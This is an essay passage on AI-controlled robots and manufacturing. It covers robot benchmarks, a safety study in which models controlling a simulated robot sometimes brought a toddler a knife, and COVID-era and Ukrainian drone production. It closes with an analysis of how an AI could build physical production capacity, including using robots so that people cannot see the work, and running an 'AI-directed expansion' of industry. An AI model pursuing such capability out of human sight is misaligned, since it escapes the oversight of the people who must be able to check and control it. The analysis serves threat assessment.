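Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index, on which relative ability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models now rank first and second. On five tests Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system now completes 43% of tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier.

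Performance is still uneven. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid and let them practise each task five times before testing them in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, the task most like factory work. All the models together placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

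Ten successes in ten trials are encouraging, but they don't show that a robot is reliable enough for a factory. A robot that succeeds only 74% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

Precise contact matters especially in machining, because a part has to sit flat and square in its vice. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in a September test by a group called Robocurve, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. That result may already be out of date, because Playground found that the leading system's odds on precision tasks had risen 21-fold in three months, after a year with no measurable progress.

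Specialised robot policies still have advantages in some work. *RoboColiseum*, a simulated contest, compared four leading language models with a dedicated policy. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the language models were much better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse at general handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. They can also be slow. In part of the contest, tasks took an average of 32.5 minutes, which rose to 58 when the model no longer received feedback on how far each movement had missed its target.

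Models can also misjudge their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in situations designed to provoke mistakes. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read about a situation, but often failed to when they controlled a simulated robot in it. The smallest model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A similar mistake beside a running lathe could injure someone.

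If these problems shrink, robots could become available to AI much as networked machine tools are. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, points out that a model running in a data centre could control any internet-connected robot without new hardware, given a software update that exposed the robot's sensors and motors. Isola also notes that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

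A factory arm's gripper and fixtures limit the new tasks a model could give it. A model could make an arm with a suction cup lift different objects, but couldn't make it tighten a vice with the cup. Most arms also stand behind a fence at one point on a production line, where a new program doesn't bring them new work.

AI might help more by making integration cheaper. In 2025 Anthropic asked employees who weren't roboticists to connect to a robot dog and program it to do various tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster at these tasks than the quickest human team. Much of the work of installing a factory robot is also connecting devices and writing code, although someone still has to bolt down the arm and make its gripper.

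The break-even formula shows why this matters in a job shop, with a worker as the flexible option and a robot as the dedicated one. Suppose a worker earning $40 an hour takes two minutes to load and unload each part, which costs $1.33. A robot does it for $0.25, including a share of its purchase price, but each new design adds $520 for teaching and new gripper fingers. The robot becomes cheaper after about 480 parts. If AI wrote the program and the existing gripper fitted, the fixed cost per design might fall to $50, and the robot would become cheaper after about 46 parts.

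Having a model control every movement live would cost too much today for a two-minute loading job. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at picking out the right object with a two-armed robot, compared with 30% for conventional software, but each attempt cost about $5. Playground projects that, if recent progress continues, a leading system could within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot test, for about $12 each. The loading job would cost much less if the model wrote a program once and the robot then repeated it without further help.

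### Medical supplies in 2020

Shortages at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic tested both flexible and dedicated production. In March 2020 a hospital in Chiari, northern Italy, was running out of valves for its breathing masks. Engineers at a small company, Isinnova, measured a valve, drew it and printed about 100 replacements within a couple of days, faster than any moulder could have made a tool and delivered parts.

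3D printers in the US produced an estimated 38 million face-shield parts and 12 million nasal swabs between mid-February and mid-July, according to a survey for US health agencies and an industry group. Many of the producers were universities, small companies and hobbyists who already owned printers. Hospitals could judge a face shield by looking at it and trying it on, so face shields were easier to accept than most medical products.

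Dedicated production then overtook printing. In April Lego adapted its moulding machines to make more than 13,000 face visors a day. If a printed headband took two hours, matching that output would have taken almost 1,100 printers running day and night. A team at the Czech Technical University in Prague designed a printable respirator, then a moulded version that a manufacturer could make at up to 10,000 a day.

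The gap was even larger for swabs. Printing produced an average of 2.4 million a month in the survey period. One company in Maine, Puritan, set out to raise its output from 20 million to 40 million a month using specialised equipment and $75.5 million from the US government.

Printers were also little help in making the filter, the most important part of a disposable mask. The filter is a mat of plastic fibres, each a few micrometres thick, which factories make by blowing molten plastic through rows of tiny holes. Someone with a printer could make a reusable frame but still had to buy the filter material.

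The Chinese carmaker BYD is the best example of Drexler's idea from this period. When it couldn't buy enough mask-making machines, it built its own. By the company's account, its engineers finished the drawings in three days and the first machine within seven more, and BYD made 90% of the roughly 1,300 parts itself. By mid-March it was producing five million masks a day. BYD's general-purpose workshops let it build dedicated machines quickly, though the company also had thousands of engineers and workers.

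### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone industry tested flexible production over a longer period and with a changing design. Ukrainian officials said the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. First-person-view drones are small aircraft, typically with four rotors, that a pilot steers through a video link. Most cost a few hundred dollars.

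CNC routers cut many of the drone frames from carbon-fibre sheet, and desktop printers make camera mounts, antenna holders and casings. Some newer drones, including the Sting interceptor from the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets, have largely printed bodies. Printing suits this work because both sides keep changing their radios, cameras and tactics, and a workshop can print a different mount the next day.

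Printing capacity was a minor constraint even at this volume. Suppose each of 4.5 million drones contains 100 grams of printed plastic. At the extrusion rate used earlier, the parts for one drone take 2.8 hours to print, so a year's supply would take 12.6 million printer-hours. About 1,800 printers running 7,000 hours a year could produce that, and at $1,000 each they would cost less than $2 million.

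The same drones need 18 million motors, as well as millions of batteries, cameras and flight controllers. Ukrainian makers bought most of these from China. When Chinese suppliers began restricting sales of some drone components in late 2024, adding printers couldn't make up the shortage. In March 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy delivered what it described as the first batch of 1,000 drones built entirely from Ukrainian components. But local motor makers still relied on imported magnets, and the controllers still needed imported chips. Dependencies of this kind also limit a machine shop's closure.

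Most of the assembly is manual. Workers solder the motor wires, fit the electronics and test each drone. If this takes two hours per drone, building 4.5 million drones a year takes nine million hours, or about 4,500 full-time workers. Ukraine could find that many people more easily than it could design a robot cell for a product that changed every few weeks.

### Value to an AI at three scales

The value of each kind of machine to an AI would depend on how much the AI is trying to make and whether it can pay people to help.

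| Scale | CNC machines and printers | Robots | Paid workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few custom parts | Essential for most accurate metal parts | Little value if people are available | Do the setup and finishing |
| Thousands of devices | Make prototypes, moulds and parts that change often | Useful for repeated handling | Cheap enough to do most of the assembly |
| Expansion of industry | Make parts for new machines, including robots | Increasingly necessary as labour runs short | Sufficient at first, but their number is nearly fixed |

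The AI could pay an online network the $710 calculated earlier for ten brackets. A robot wouldn't reduce that price much, because even a very capable humanoid would need a mill to cut the metal. Skilled machinists can do without CNC by turning the handles of a manual mill, but they would take longer, struggle with complex curves, and still need the mill. People are therefore a much closer substitute for robots than for machine tools.

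Robots become more valuable if the AI can't hire people or wants to keep them from seeing the work. It would then need robots to clamp the block, clean the part and assemble the product. A mill with nobody to load it would be nearly useless after the first part, so the first capable robot could be worth more than a second mill.

In production runs of thousands, moulds save far more money than assembly robots. Suppose an AI is producing 5,000 devices, each with 20 different plastic parts that cost the same as in the break-even example. Making the parts on flexible machines would cost about $4 million, while moulding them would cost $500,000. If each device takes half an hour to assemble, human assembly at $40 an hour would cost $100,000 in total, so even a free robot that did all the assembly could save no more than $100,000.

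Frequent design changes would remove the moulds' advantage. If the AI redesigned every part after each 500 devices, it would need ten sets of moulds, and both methods would cost about $4.1 million. Flexible machines would then be the better choice if the AI expected more changes than that, or if waiting for each new set of moulds would stop production. Testing designs in simulation could favour moulds by letting the AI settle on one design sooner.

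When industry as a whole expands, the supply of workers becomes the main argument for robots. The International Federation of Robotics' latest average of 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and a stock of 5 million robots imply about 330 million workers. Müller's figures for the previous year imply about 260 million. Robots couldn't quickly replace that many people at the current rate of production. The federation expects companies to install 806,000 robots in 2029. At that annual rate, replacing a tenth of the workforce would take more than ten years, even if each robot ran around the clock and did the work of three people.

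An AI-directed expansion would therefore depend heavily on people at first. But the number of workers can't double every year. If output per worker stayed the same, four doublings of manufacturing would require 4 to 5 billion workers, more than the world's labour force today. Well before then, growth would depend on robots or on machinery that needs far fewer workers, and Drexler's single-motion devices could provide much of that machinery.

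Robots need machined parts, so a shortage of machine tools would slow robot production. If robots were scarce, more machine tools would sit idle until workers could load them.
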